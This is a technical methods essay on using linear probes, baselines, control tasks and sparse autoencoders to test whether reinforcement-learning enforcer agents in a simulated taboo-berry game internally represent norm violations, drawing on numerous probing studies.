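A probe that always outputs "no violation" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% on violators and 100% on the others. A probe that detects only whether A is about to strike is right on 80% of the violators and 97.8% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 89% and a plain accuracy of 96%. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) also reports the share of the possible improvement over constant guessing that a probe achieves, which here would be (0.96 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 60%.

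An agent with no variable for violations could produce all these figures. In the taboo-berry agent, the score for firing is a linear function of the LSTM's output, so a linear probe can always find it. The same is true of the value estimate, so a probe can also read how much reward the agent expects, which may rise when a profitable target is near.

One remedy is to compute balanced accuracy separately for the opportunities that ended in a strike and those that did not. Within each group, a probe that detects only the strike makes the same prediction every time and scores 50%. But A let only 20 unpunished violators pass, so the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 100 such cases, or 5,000 opportunities at these rates, and more if many of them are successive frames of one encounter.

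The remedy is also incomplete because A samples its actions from its policy. A violator whom A did not strike may have faced a 40% chance of a strike, and an innocent player a 1% chance. A probe that detects this probability can distinguish the two players without any information about violations. The comparison should therefore match violators with innocent players whom A was equally likely to strike, though ordinary play may supply very few such pairs.

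### Scenes that separate the labels

Experimenters can create the missing cases by changing only one feature of a scene. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) demonstrates this method with two agents that walk to one of two end points, in a world where the type of floor and the location of the reward normally go together. The experimenters could not tell from ordinary episodes which cue an agent followed. When they varied the floor independently of the reward, one agent still went to the reward and the other followed the floor.

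In the taboo-berry game, an experimenter could save an ordinary episode at some step, copy it, and change one fact in the copy. A's memory would be identical in both versions up to that change.

*Violators without the mark.* The experimenter can hide B's mark by restoring one pixel of A's image to its ordinary colour. A must have seen B eat the berry, because otherwise the scene contains no evidence of a violation. If a probe still distinguishes B from an innocent player, A's hidden state carries information about the act as well as the appearance. A failure is less informative, because A never needed to remember the act while the mark was visible.

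*Marked innocents.* In ordinary play, A often meets marked players it did not see eating, so it cannot tell an innocent player who arrives already marked from a violator. The scene is therefore informative only if A watches B throughout as B eats only permitted berries and then changes colour. If the probe still classifies B as a violator, it is responding to the mark or to an inference that the mark implies a violation, which was always correct in training. The tests by Köster and colleagues in empty rooms cannot settle this, because the marked player had no history there. They also included no unmarked player, so they do not show that the agents would have spared one. Adding a player in a third colour, equally rare but with no reward for hitting it, would test whether the response is to novelty.

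*Equal payoffs.* Separating violation from profit takes the most work because the experimenter must train a new population. Changing the payoffs at test time has no effect on agents that no longer learn and cannot see them. Agents trained to lose 20 points for every hit have no reason to fire, while agents trained to earn 15 for every hit have reason to fire at everybody. Either way, the enforcement that the study set out to explain is likely to disappear. A less drastic design keeps the usual payoffs and adds a bounty. The game occasionally gives a random player a new colour and awards 15 points for hitting that player, who has broken no rule. The agents can then learn to hit profitable players who are not violators, but they may come to treat bounty players and violators alike, since hitting either earns the same reward.

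A can see many violators that it cannot yet hit. These cases are easy to collect because they come from ordinary play. They separate a violation from an immediate strike but not from a plan to chase the violator, so labels with longer horizons are necessary. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, A may also be unable to hit a violator within range. The beam stops at the first agent it hits, so another player can shield the violator, and A cannot fire again until the beam recovers.

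Violations that the agent let pass also take no extra work to collect, but the agent's behaviour determines which ones enter the sample. A may have spared B because it never registered the violation, in which case a correct probe should not detect one. Violations that occur while A's beam is recovering give a fairer sample, because A cannot strike then, regardless of how it represents the player in front of it.

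In a population with one taboo on a poisonous berry and another on a harmless one, players who ate either berry look the same to an enforcer, who earns the same reward for punishing them. Comparing the two taboos is therefore useful only when A looks at a berry or watches somebody eat one, not when A faces a marked player. Comparing the harmless forbidden berry with a permitted one then separates the taboo from the poison. Colour is still a confound because the same berries are forbidden in every episode. Removing it requires further populations in which other colours are forbidden.

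Most of these scenes lie outside the agents' training experience, so a probe can fail on them because the hidden states are unlike those it was trained on. Köster and colleagues found that their agents behaved as expected in empty rooms they had never seen, which is somewhat reassuring, but good behaviour does not guarantee that the hidden states stay familiar. An experimenter should also stage ordinary violators and ordinary innocents in the same way. If the probe fails on those, the experimenter cannot conclude anything about violations from its failure on the altered scenes.

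### Collecting and splitting the data

Consecutive frames are nearly identical. If B carries its mark for 40 steps and the experimenter randomly assigns 80% of frames to training, a test frame from the middle of that period has a 96% chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The probe can then succeed by recognising that particular period. All frames from an episode must therefore go in the same set. Allchin divided the data 70/30 by episode, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, divided theirs 80/20. *MotionMEM* (2026), a study of robot policies, divided whole episodes into five groups and tested the probe on each group in turn. It chose the probe's settings using only the training episodes, since tuning on the test episodes would also inflate the score.

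*MotionMEM* also weights each episode equally by dividing each frame's weight by the number of frames from that episode. Otherwise, one violator who escaped punishment for 600 steps would count as much as sixty punished within ten steps. Experimenters studying violations should apply this weighting separately to violations and non-violations and then average the two accuracies, because episodes without violations would otherwise dominate the result.

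Splitting the data by episode still leaves the same players in both the training and test sets. If one agent commits most of the violations, a probe may learn to recognise how that agent moves rather than the violation itself. The test set should therefore contain violators that were absent from the training set. Each game takes eight players from a population of 12, which leaves too few agents for two separate groups. However, Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules, so an experimenter could bring in violators from another population with the same taboo. The newcomers' unfamiliar habits might affect the enforcer's behaviour, so the experimenter should check that it still punishes them.

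Detecting violations of rules it wasn't trained on is a harder test for a probe. Li and colleagues trained on 33 of their norms and tested on the other 17, with a separate model for each family of norms, so each test norm was a new variant of a familiar kind. An experimenter can run a modest version of this test with the two-taboo populations by training the probe on players who eat the poisonous berry and testing it on those who eat the harmless forbidden one. The experimenter has to hide the mark in both sets, or the probe will pass by detecting the mark.

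The remaining problem is that agents that have learned to comply commit few violations. The time agents spend marked is a poor measure of how often they violate the rule because, as Köster and colleagues warn, it also falls when agents punish violators faster. The experimenter should therefore count violations rather than marked frames when deciding whether there are enough data.

Researchers can get more violations without changing the probed agent by having other players commit them. Li and colleagues put at least one scripted violator in every learning episode. In the taboo-berry game, the violators could be agents saved early in training or players that move at random, which would sometimes eat forbidden berries by accident. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used random actions, collecting 1,000 episodes to cover a broad range of situations.

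Allchin measured how much the choice of data can affect a probe's results. The agents in that study steered small machines whose current state they could not see, and a probe tested whether their networks tracked it. The state is easy to guess when an agent keeps its machine in a few states, so Allchin repeated the probing on random play. Of the 106 machines whose state the agents had apparently failed to learn, 102 were classified the same way again, along with ten new ones. The change was small, but those agents had already visited at least 93% of the states in their own play. The effect could be larger for a population that almost never breaks its rule, because its play covers the states much less fully.

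Extra frames also cannot make up for a lack of separate populations. Agents that train together shape one another's behaviour, so Köster and colleagues treated each population of 12 as a single data point in their statistics. Twelve successful probes from one population show that its members carry the information, but they count as only one observation of whether training under a taboo tends to produce it.

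## Training a linear probe on the policy's internal state

A probe may have little more than a hundred weights, so training it is quick once the labelled episodes exist. The experimenter freezes the agent's weights so that it stops learning, lets it play, and saves every layer's activations at every step alongside the labels from the game's records. The probe learns to predict a label from one layer's activations, using the training episodes. The experimenter then scores it on the held-out episodes and repeats the process for each layer and each agent.

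The agent should choose its own actions during these recordings. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a simulated aircraft whose steering an outside supervisor sometimes took over for 10 or 20 steps. During the takeover, the policy's memory kept updating on observations that resulted from the supervisor's manoeuvres, and facts about the task then became harder to decode from the memory. An experimenter who steers agent A towards a staged violation risks the same effect.

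A label such as "unpunished violator" must also specify which player it refers to, because A has one hidden state and may have several players in view. The simplest choice is the nearest player, as in the control agent with the extra input. Alternatives are "any player in view" or a separate label for each direction from A. This choice can determine the result. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders applied to foraging agents' recurrent states recovered positions measured from the centre of the map, but decoded distances from the agent itself only at chance level.

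### From a hidden state to a probability

A logistic-regression probe has a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the hidden state *h*, and a single extra number *b*, the bias. It computes a score called the logit and converts it into a probability:

logit = *w*·*h* + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−logit))

For example, suppose a toy hidden state is (1.0, 0.4) and the probe has weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5. The logit is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the predicted probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 0.75. A positive logit means a probability above one half, so the probe would classify this state as a violation.

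Training chooses the weights and bias that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ Σ *w*ᵢ²

over *N* labelled states, where *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The first part is the same cross-entropy loss that trains the Classifier Norm Model's classifier. If the toy state did come from a violation, it adds 0.29 to the sum, and if it did not, 1.39. Each training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to (*y* − *p*)*h*. For a true violation and a step size of 1, ignoring the penalty, the weights become (2.25, −0.9) and the bias −0.25, which raises the probability for this state to 0.84.

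The second part of the formula, the regularisation penalty, discourages large weights, which matters because violations are scarce. The taboo-berry agent's LSTM outputs 128 numbers, and a linear probe with 128 weights and a bias can perfectly fit any labelling of 129 states, even a random one, as long as the states are affinely independent. A larger λ penalises such accidental fits more heavily. The experimenter should rescale every unit to the same spread before training the probe, because otherwise the penalty weighs more on units with small values.

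Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten settings for each probe, such as different values of λ, and chose among them on validation data. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is useful when violations are rare because it does not depend on a cut-off. A probe trained on unbalanced data may rank violations correctly and still give nearly all of them a probability below one half. The experimenter can improve such a probe's balanced accuracy by giving violations more weight in training or choosing a lower cut-off on the validation episodes.

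### Which layer to read

In the taboo-berry agent, only the LSTM has a memory. A probe on the 64-unit layer just before it therefore measures what the agent, A, can see now, while a probe on the LSTM also measures what A remembers. If another agent, B, breaks the rule and walks out of A's view, and only the LSTM probe still detects a violator nearby, A has remembered something about B.

A linear probe can read either of two vectors in an LSTM, the memory vector *m* (usually called the cell state) or the output. The network computes the output as *o* ⊙ tanh(*m*), where *o* is a gate with values between 0 and 1. If an entry of the cell state is 2 and its gate is 0.02, the output is only about 0.02, so the cell state can hold information that barely affects the output. In the taboo-berry agent, the cell state can affect the current action only through the output. The cell state is therefore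 the vector to probe for what the agent has stored, and the output is the one to probe for what it can act on now.

Some agents use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler network with a single recurrent vector. Others, such as Conrad and colleagues' aircraft, have separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value. For these agents, the probe should be trained on the network that chooses actions. The taboo-berry agent uses one LSTM for both purposes, so a violation variable in it might serve only to predict reward.

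A transformer policy divides its input into tokens and has a residual stream for each token at every layer. The best place to probe is the token at which the network is about to output its action, because the information behind that choice must have reached that token by then. One token later, the input includes the chosen action, so a probe could read from it whether A had fired.

It is hard to guess which layer to probe. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, probe accuracy on the hidden subgoals jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway up the six layers, and it fell in versions of the network trained for more than 100,000 steps. Experimenters should therefore probe every layer at several stages of training. They should also report all the scores or choose the layer using validation episodes, because the best of many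 test scores will be partly due to luck.

### Why time since the violation matters

When the experimenter hides the mark or B leaves the window, A has to rely on memory. A single probe trained on all the steps after a violation is then a poor test, because it could score 80% by being almost perfect two steps after the violation and no better than guessing after thirty.

Fitting a separate probe for each delay avoids this. For a delay of ten steps, the positive examples are A's hidden states ten steps after it saw someone eat a forbidden berry. The negative examples should be its hidden states ten steps after it saw someone eat a permitted one, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting that someone ate recently.

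In their study of cooking partners who worked at different speeds, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained separate probes for each time *t* on the agent's hidden states, averaged from the start of the episode to *t*. They trained on 16 of the 20 random seeds for each combination of partner speeds and tested on the other four. Accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. Averaging suits a trait that stays fixed for the whole episode, but it would be misleading for a single event, because an average over thirty steps includes the moment of eating even if the agent's hidden state no longer encodes it by the end. A study of violations should therefore use the state at one step.

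Training a separate probe for each delay also helps to distinguish forgetting from a change in how the network stores information about the violation. The network may store it along one direction at first and along another a few steps later. A probe trained at a delay of 2 steps would then fail at 20, while a probe trained at 20 would succeed. Testing each probe at every other delay reveals such changes. When they occur, removing one fixed direction would leave the information intact at other delays.

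Long delays after a violation leave few examples of violators who are still unpunished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population punishes half of its remaining violators every ten steps. Of 600 violations, 75 would still be unpunished after 30 steps and about nine after 60. These remaining cases are also unusual, since the violators probably stayed away from other players. The experimenter can keep more examples by disabling the other players' beams in the recorded episodes, but A would then observe a society unlike the one it trained in.

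### What a comparison with the observation shows

The hidden state may contain a fact just because the fact was plain in the agent's input. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw observation to find out how much the network has contributed.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues made this comparison in 2018, in one of the earliest probing studies of agents trained together. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent observed 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes, set aside a quarter for testing, and fitted a separate linear probe at each of the 25 steps to predict where each agent would end up.

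A linear probe on the first hidden layer predicted another agent's landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and it beat chance from the first step. Probes on the observation were less accurate, and probes on the agent's own actions did no better than chance.

Under the standard training method, each agent tended to go to a particular landmark, a problem much like that of one player committing most of the violations. In one run, the third agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three. A read-out could predict that agent's landmark almost perfectly without using the hidden state. For the probing results, the researchers therefore trained agents whose order they shuffled at the start of each episode.

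These agents had no memory, so everything their hidden layers contained about a given episode came from those 14 numbers. The network had made information about where the others were going easier for a linear probe to read, but it could not have added any.

A linear probe can detect violations from a policy's hidden units even when it cannot detect them from the inputs those units are computed from. Suppose a rule forbids red berries on the left half of the map and blue berries on the right. Let *r* be 1 for a red berry and 0 for a blue one, and let *s* be 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The violations are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the permitted acts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, so any linear probe on *r* and *s* gives them the same average logit and cannot score both violations above zero and both permitted acts below. But if a hidden unit computes *u* = max(0,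 *r* + *s* − 1), the sum 1 − *r* − *s* + 2*u* is 1 for each violation and 0 for each permitted act, so a linear probe that also takes *u* as input can classify all four cases correctly.

In the taboo-berry game, a better score from the hidden state than from the image would be only weak evidence that the agent represents violations. The image has 675 numbers, three for each of 225 squares. A marked player can stand on almost any square, so a linear probe on the image has to learn the mark's colour separately for every square. The agent's network may have gathered the information about marks into a few units, which would help the agent aim at marked players even if the network represented nothing about rules.

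If an agent has memory, comparing a probe on its hidden state with a baseline probe on only the current image is unfair, because the hidden state also depends on earlier images. The baseline probe should receive the preceding images too, at least back to the moment of the violation.

### Probing for an agent's future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of baseline on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers keeps an 8-by-8 grid of memory, with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square, so they gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push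 a box off it. Either label could also be "never". They could assign the labels only after an episode ended, since both depend on what the agent went on to do.

The smallest probes took the 32 numbers for one square as input and assigned it one of five labels, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Larger probes also used the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. The training data came from 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 steps, and the test data came from another 1,000 episodes on different levels. Most squares had the label "never", so Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. The F1 score for one label is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of squares assigned that label that actually have it, and *R* is the share of squares with that label that the probe labels correctly. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five labels, so rare labels count as much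 as common ones.

| Label | Squares the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline for the agent's approach scored 0.90 on "never" and zero on three of the four directions. Those zeros lower the macro average but would have been hard to detect from plain accuracy. Reading nine squares instead of one roughly doubled the baseline scores but raised the scores from the agent's memory by less than 0.09, so the memory for a single square already reflected much of what was happening elsewhere on the board. Because a baseline's score depends so much on what its probe can read, a probe that reads all 128 numbers of an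 LSTM should be compared with a baseline that reads the whole image.

Another probe on the same agent largely failed. It used 10,240 weights to predict, from an entire layer, the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, from one to ten. It did only slightly better than a probe on the raw observation. The agent's memory held much information about its future moves, but organized by place rather than by time. A violation probe could likewise fail because its label is wrong, for instance if the label refers to "the nearest player" when the agent tracks places where a target is likely to appear. The taboo-berry agent's LSTM has no grid to suggest which labels to try, so an experimenter would have to test several.

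A low probe score is easier to interpret alongside an upper limit, which Allchin obtained by training networks of the same design directly on the correct answers. In one task, the agent had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. A GRU trained on the answers did this perfectly, scoring about 46 percentage points above always guessing the more common state. Probes of GRU agents trained only on reward, using a strong training method, scored only 13 to 20 points above that baseline. The network design can represent the full answer, so the shortfall came from what the agents had learned from reward. The same test would suit the version of the taboo-berry game with hidden marks. If a network of the agent's design cannot learn to identify violators even from labelled examples, a null result from the agent is not evidence about its incentives.

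### Features found without labels

A supervised probe finds only what the experimenter labelled. Inspecting individual units doesn't solve this problem, because a policy typically tracks more quantities than a layer has units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each unit then mixes parts of many quantities, and that one quantity, such as what a robot's gripper is doing, spreads over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these quantities. It converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Each entry in the list is called a *feature* and ideally responds to one recognisable thing.

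Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent that must infer a hidden rule, with no other agents present to punish it. The agent, a six-layer transformer, sees a board of nine objects and puts them one at a time into four buckets. One of two rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the two rules assign every shape to different buckets. The agent learns which rule applies only from accepted and rejected moves. After training, it often tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected the move.

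The researchers saved the network's 256-number state at the points where it chose an object's coordinates and a bucket. They trained the autoencoder to minimise

‖ĥ − *h*‖² + β‖*z*‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where *h* is the saved state, *z* is the sparse list, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The middle term is the sum of the entries of *z*, and it pushes most of them to zero. In the last term, ℓ is the agent's own scores for its possible actions and ℓ̂ is a prediction of them from *z*, so the autoencoder also learns to preserve information about what the agent is about to do.

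To match features with concepts such as "the agent is choosing a star", Tan and colleagues calculated how often the concept was present when each feature was active, and kept the features for which this was at least 80%. Over 10,000 held-out states, when a concept was present, at least one of its features was active 79% of the time for shapes and 100% of the time for buckets. But when at least one of a bucket's features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. Each feature had few false positives, but they occurred in different states for different features, so the combined error was much larger.

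Some single features had a clearer meaning. One was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent sent squares to bucket 2, a move that only one rule accepts, and these moves were consistently correct. This feature seems to reflect a rule the agent had already worked out. The measured scores are weaker evidence of this, because they concern the shape and bucket of the agent's own move, and the training formula rewards features that predict the move. Applied to an enforcer, the same formula would favour features for "about to strike" over features for "has broken the rule". An experimenter looking for features that represent rule-breaking should therefore set α to zero.

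The supervised probe is the better tool when the label is known, as it is in the taboo-berry game. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 classification tasks, mainly using the 2024 language model Gemma-2-9B. Adding probes built on sparse features to a set of ordinary methods did not improve results overall, even when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, the sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression. A study of violations would face most of these conditions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute part of the result to the sparse list containing less information than the original state, which it reconstructs imperfectly. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers cannot say in advance which concept they are looking for.

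An enforcement study can also use sparse features to check what a probe has detected. If the probe finds violators, the experimenter can look at which features are active for them and inspect the scenes where each feature is strongest. A feature that is also active for any rare colour, or for any player within easy reach, would point to an unlabelled confound. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) offers a systematic way to do this for robots, by scoring features against events extracted from the recorded behaviour rather than from the autoencoder. In a simulated society, the events would come from the game's log of meals and beam hits. If each of 10,000 features had a 1% chance of matching a given event by accident, about 100 would do so, so the experimenter should pick features on one set of episodes and confirm them on another.

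## Checking whether the probe's accuracy means anything

Suppose a probe on agent A's LSTM detects unpunished violators in held-out episodes with a balanced accuracy of 90%. Training under a taboo may have had little to do with this score. The image may show who broke the rule, an untrained network may preserve the same information, or the probe may rely on other facts that together predict the answer. These explanations are especially plausible for small agents because their inputs are simple, they keep meeting the same few players, and violations become rare as they learn. Each explanation can be tested, and most of the tests need only recorded episodes and new probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, includes several of these tests in its standards for probing research.

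### Answers already in the input

In the taboo-berry game, any network that passes colours forward will carry the mark to the layer under study, so a probe can score well by detecting the mark alone. Two signs of this are that the probe does as well on the layer before the LSTM as on the LSTM itself, and that it fails once the experimenter hides the mark. The control is a baseline probe trained on the agent's observations, including recent frames if the agent has a memory.

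The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* have the same problem, because body colour reveals recent conduct. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to inferring that a child has stolen a cookie because there is still chocolate on its face. A probe that identifies free-riders from such an agent's internal states may be detecting only their colour.

The classifier's bit is also a direct input to these agents' LSTMs, so a probe of the LSTM could decode "the group would punish this" even if the agent had learned to ignore the bit. Probing the 64 units that come before the bit enters the network would test whether the policy has learned any of this independently of the classifier.

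Beating the observation baseline doesn't prove that the agent learned anything, however, because a probe on an untrained network can beat it too. The earlier rule forbids red berries on the left of the map and blue ones on the right. If *r* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and *s* is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, no linear probe on *r* and *s* can separate violations from permitted acts. A linear probe can separate them if it also reads one hidden unit, *u* = max(0, *r* − *s*). The score 1 + 2*r* − 2*s* − 4*u* is 1 for both violations and −1 for both permitted acts. Any unit of the form max(0, *ar* + *bs*) also works if *a* and *b* have opposite signs, which is true of about half of all randomly weighted units.

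### What an untrained network retains

A recurrent network mixes each new input into what it already holds, so its state depends on earlier inputs whatever its weights are. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a network with fixed random weights and train only a simple read-out on the resulting activity. A probe on an untrained recurrent agent is the same kind of read-out.

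In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) trained classifiers to recognise phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from the activations of three speech-processing networks and their randomly weighted copies. When the classifiers used a single time step, they did only slightly better on one of the trained networks than on its random copy. When they used activations pooled over the whole utterance, they did clearly better on the trained networks. A violation probe has to work from a single step, where its accuracy on an untrained network can be closest to its accuracy on a trained one.

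How long an untrained LSTM retains a trace of an event depends on its starting weights. If its forget gates are near 0.5, each memory entry halves at every step, and about 0.1% of the trace remains after ten steps. A common alternative starts the gates near 0.73, which leaves about 4%. A weakly regularised probe may still amplify these small traces, because a simulated network has almost no noise to hide them. If the trained agent has learned to remember violations, the gap between its probe accuracy and the untrained network's should grow with the time since the violation.

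The trained and untrained networks must process the same observations. An untrained agent moves at random and would see different scenes, so the experimenter should replay the trained agent's recorded observations through the untrained network. Reddy (2026), in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations*, did this with 64-unit networks that had learned to store and repeat short sequences of bits. Reddy measured how much of the hidden state's movement from one step to the next was predictable, on average, from the current state. After training, the share was about 94% for LSTMs and GRUs, which both use gates, and 55% for a simpler recurrent design. At initialisation the order was reversed, with about 27% for the gated networks and 66% for the simpler design, so the trained ordering resulted from learning and not from the gates alone.

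A probe can also score surprisingly well on a model with random weights. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a logistic-regression probe to identify parts of speech from the activations of GPT-2, an early language model. The probe scored 89.6% on the trained model and 38.8% on a copy with random weights, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored only 12.6%. GPT-2's training therefore added about 51 percentage points to the probe's score, rather than the 77 points implied by comparing it with the most common answer.

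A control using an untrained network cannot show whether the information came from learning to forage or learning to enforce the rule, because the untrained network has learned neither. Separating the two requires agents that learned everything except the rule. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a similar test on language models. Researchers trained a model on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

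Köster and colleagues' populations allow the same test, because the harmless teal berry is taboo under the "silly rule" but not under the "important rule". With the mark hidden, the experimenter can train probes in both kinds of population to detect that another player has just eaten a teal berry. If the scores are equal, the taboo did not create the information the probes detect, and the agents probably registered the colour for some other reason. There are 15 populations under each rule, so the test compares two sets of 15 scores.

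### When the probe does the work

Suppose A's hidden state records which of the 24 types of berry B last ate, but doesn't group the two forbidden types together. A probe can still learn from the experimenter's labels that those two types count as violations. It will then score well because its own weights, rather than the agent's, encode the taboo.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The paper's probes identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The measure, *selectivity*, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on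 the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, did not help.

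Belinkov points out that these control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. In the taboo-berry game, berry types can take the place of words. The experimenter picks two types at random, calls them "forbidden", and trains a probe to detect players who have just eaten one. There are 276 possible pairs, and only one is the real taboo. If the probe does about as well on most of the others, A's hidden state contains berry colours and the probe learned the rule from its training labels. If the real pair beats 99 random ones, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 100.

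In this version, every pair of colours should have the same number of examples, because players seldom eat forbidden berries. Pink and teal may also be easy to tell from the other colours for reasons unrelated to the taboo, so the experimenter should check that the pair does not give the highest accuracy in populations without rules.

A control task can change the conclusion drawn from a probe's accuracy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes on six language models to test whether their activations contained the answers to 12 simple tasks. In one task, naming an object's colour, the correct answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked words in 82–88% of cases, an apparent success in all six models. But control probes, trained on answers shuffled among the objects, scored 88–99%, because there are so few common colour words that ten guesses cover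 most of them whatever the object is. Nadaf required a selectivity (real minus control accuracy) of at least 0.05 and therefore rejected all six results. A violation probe could also score well by guessing common answers, so its real and control scores should both be balanced accuracies.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because accuracy on them depends on the network as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran a control task on both versions of GPT-2, and their logistic-regression probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one. They also tested a method that has the model answer through a learned prompt. It had the worst selectivity of their three methods, but it extracted the least from the random network, which suggests that it learned the least by itself.

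Hewitt and Liang's results fit this objection. The same kind of linear probe had a control accuracy of about 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. They attribute the gap to word identity being easier to read from the first layer. So control accuracy partly measures how well a layer preserves the identity of its inputs. A's hidden state could preserve every berry's colour, which would raise control accuracy, and also represent violations. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers or agents.

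Selectivity can reveal an effect of training that a comparison of accuracy with an untrained baseline misses. A linear probe scored 96.6% on the real task using ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% using an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word embeddings. Training seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words. An agent may therefore have learned something about violations even if a probe is no more accurate on it than on an untrained network.

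Belinkov reports that some researchers reject the preference for simple probes, arguing that the most powerful probe best estimates how much information a layer contains. This is reasonable if the question is whether anyone could recover the fact from the layer. In an enforcement study, what the agent can act on matters more, and a linear probe on the LSTM's output has the same access to that output as the linear layer that chooses the taboo-berry agent's actions.

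### Too few independent events

A linear probe with a bias on the LSTM's 128 outputs can fit nearly any random labelling even well beyond the 129 states for which a perfect fit is certain. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of ways of labelling *N* points in *d* dimensions that such a probe can fit perfectly:

2 Σ C(*N* − 1, *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *d*

C(*N* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N* − 1. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no *d* + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. In two dimensions, no three can lie on a line. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels, as in the rule about red and blue berries.

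Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the share of all labellings that the probe can fit. This share equals the chance of getting at most *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 128 units:

| Labelled states | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 129 | 100% |
| 200 | 99.998% |
| 258 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.8% |

A probe that perfectly separates 200 training states could have done the same with almost any random labels, so its training accuracy is no evidence that the agent represents rule violations.

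This problem can remain even with thousands of frames. Suppose the data contain 8,000 frames from 200 encounters, each 40 frames long. If A's hidden state barely changes during an encounter, the frames form 200 tight clumps. The probe then only has to separate the clumps, so it can fit almost any assignment of labels to encounters. Splitting off a test set by frame would hide this, because the test frames would come from the same clumps as the training frames.

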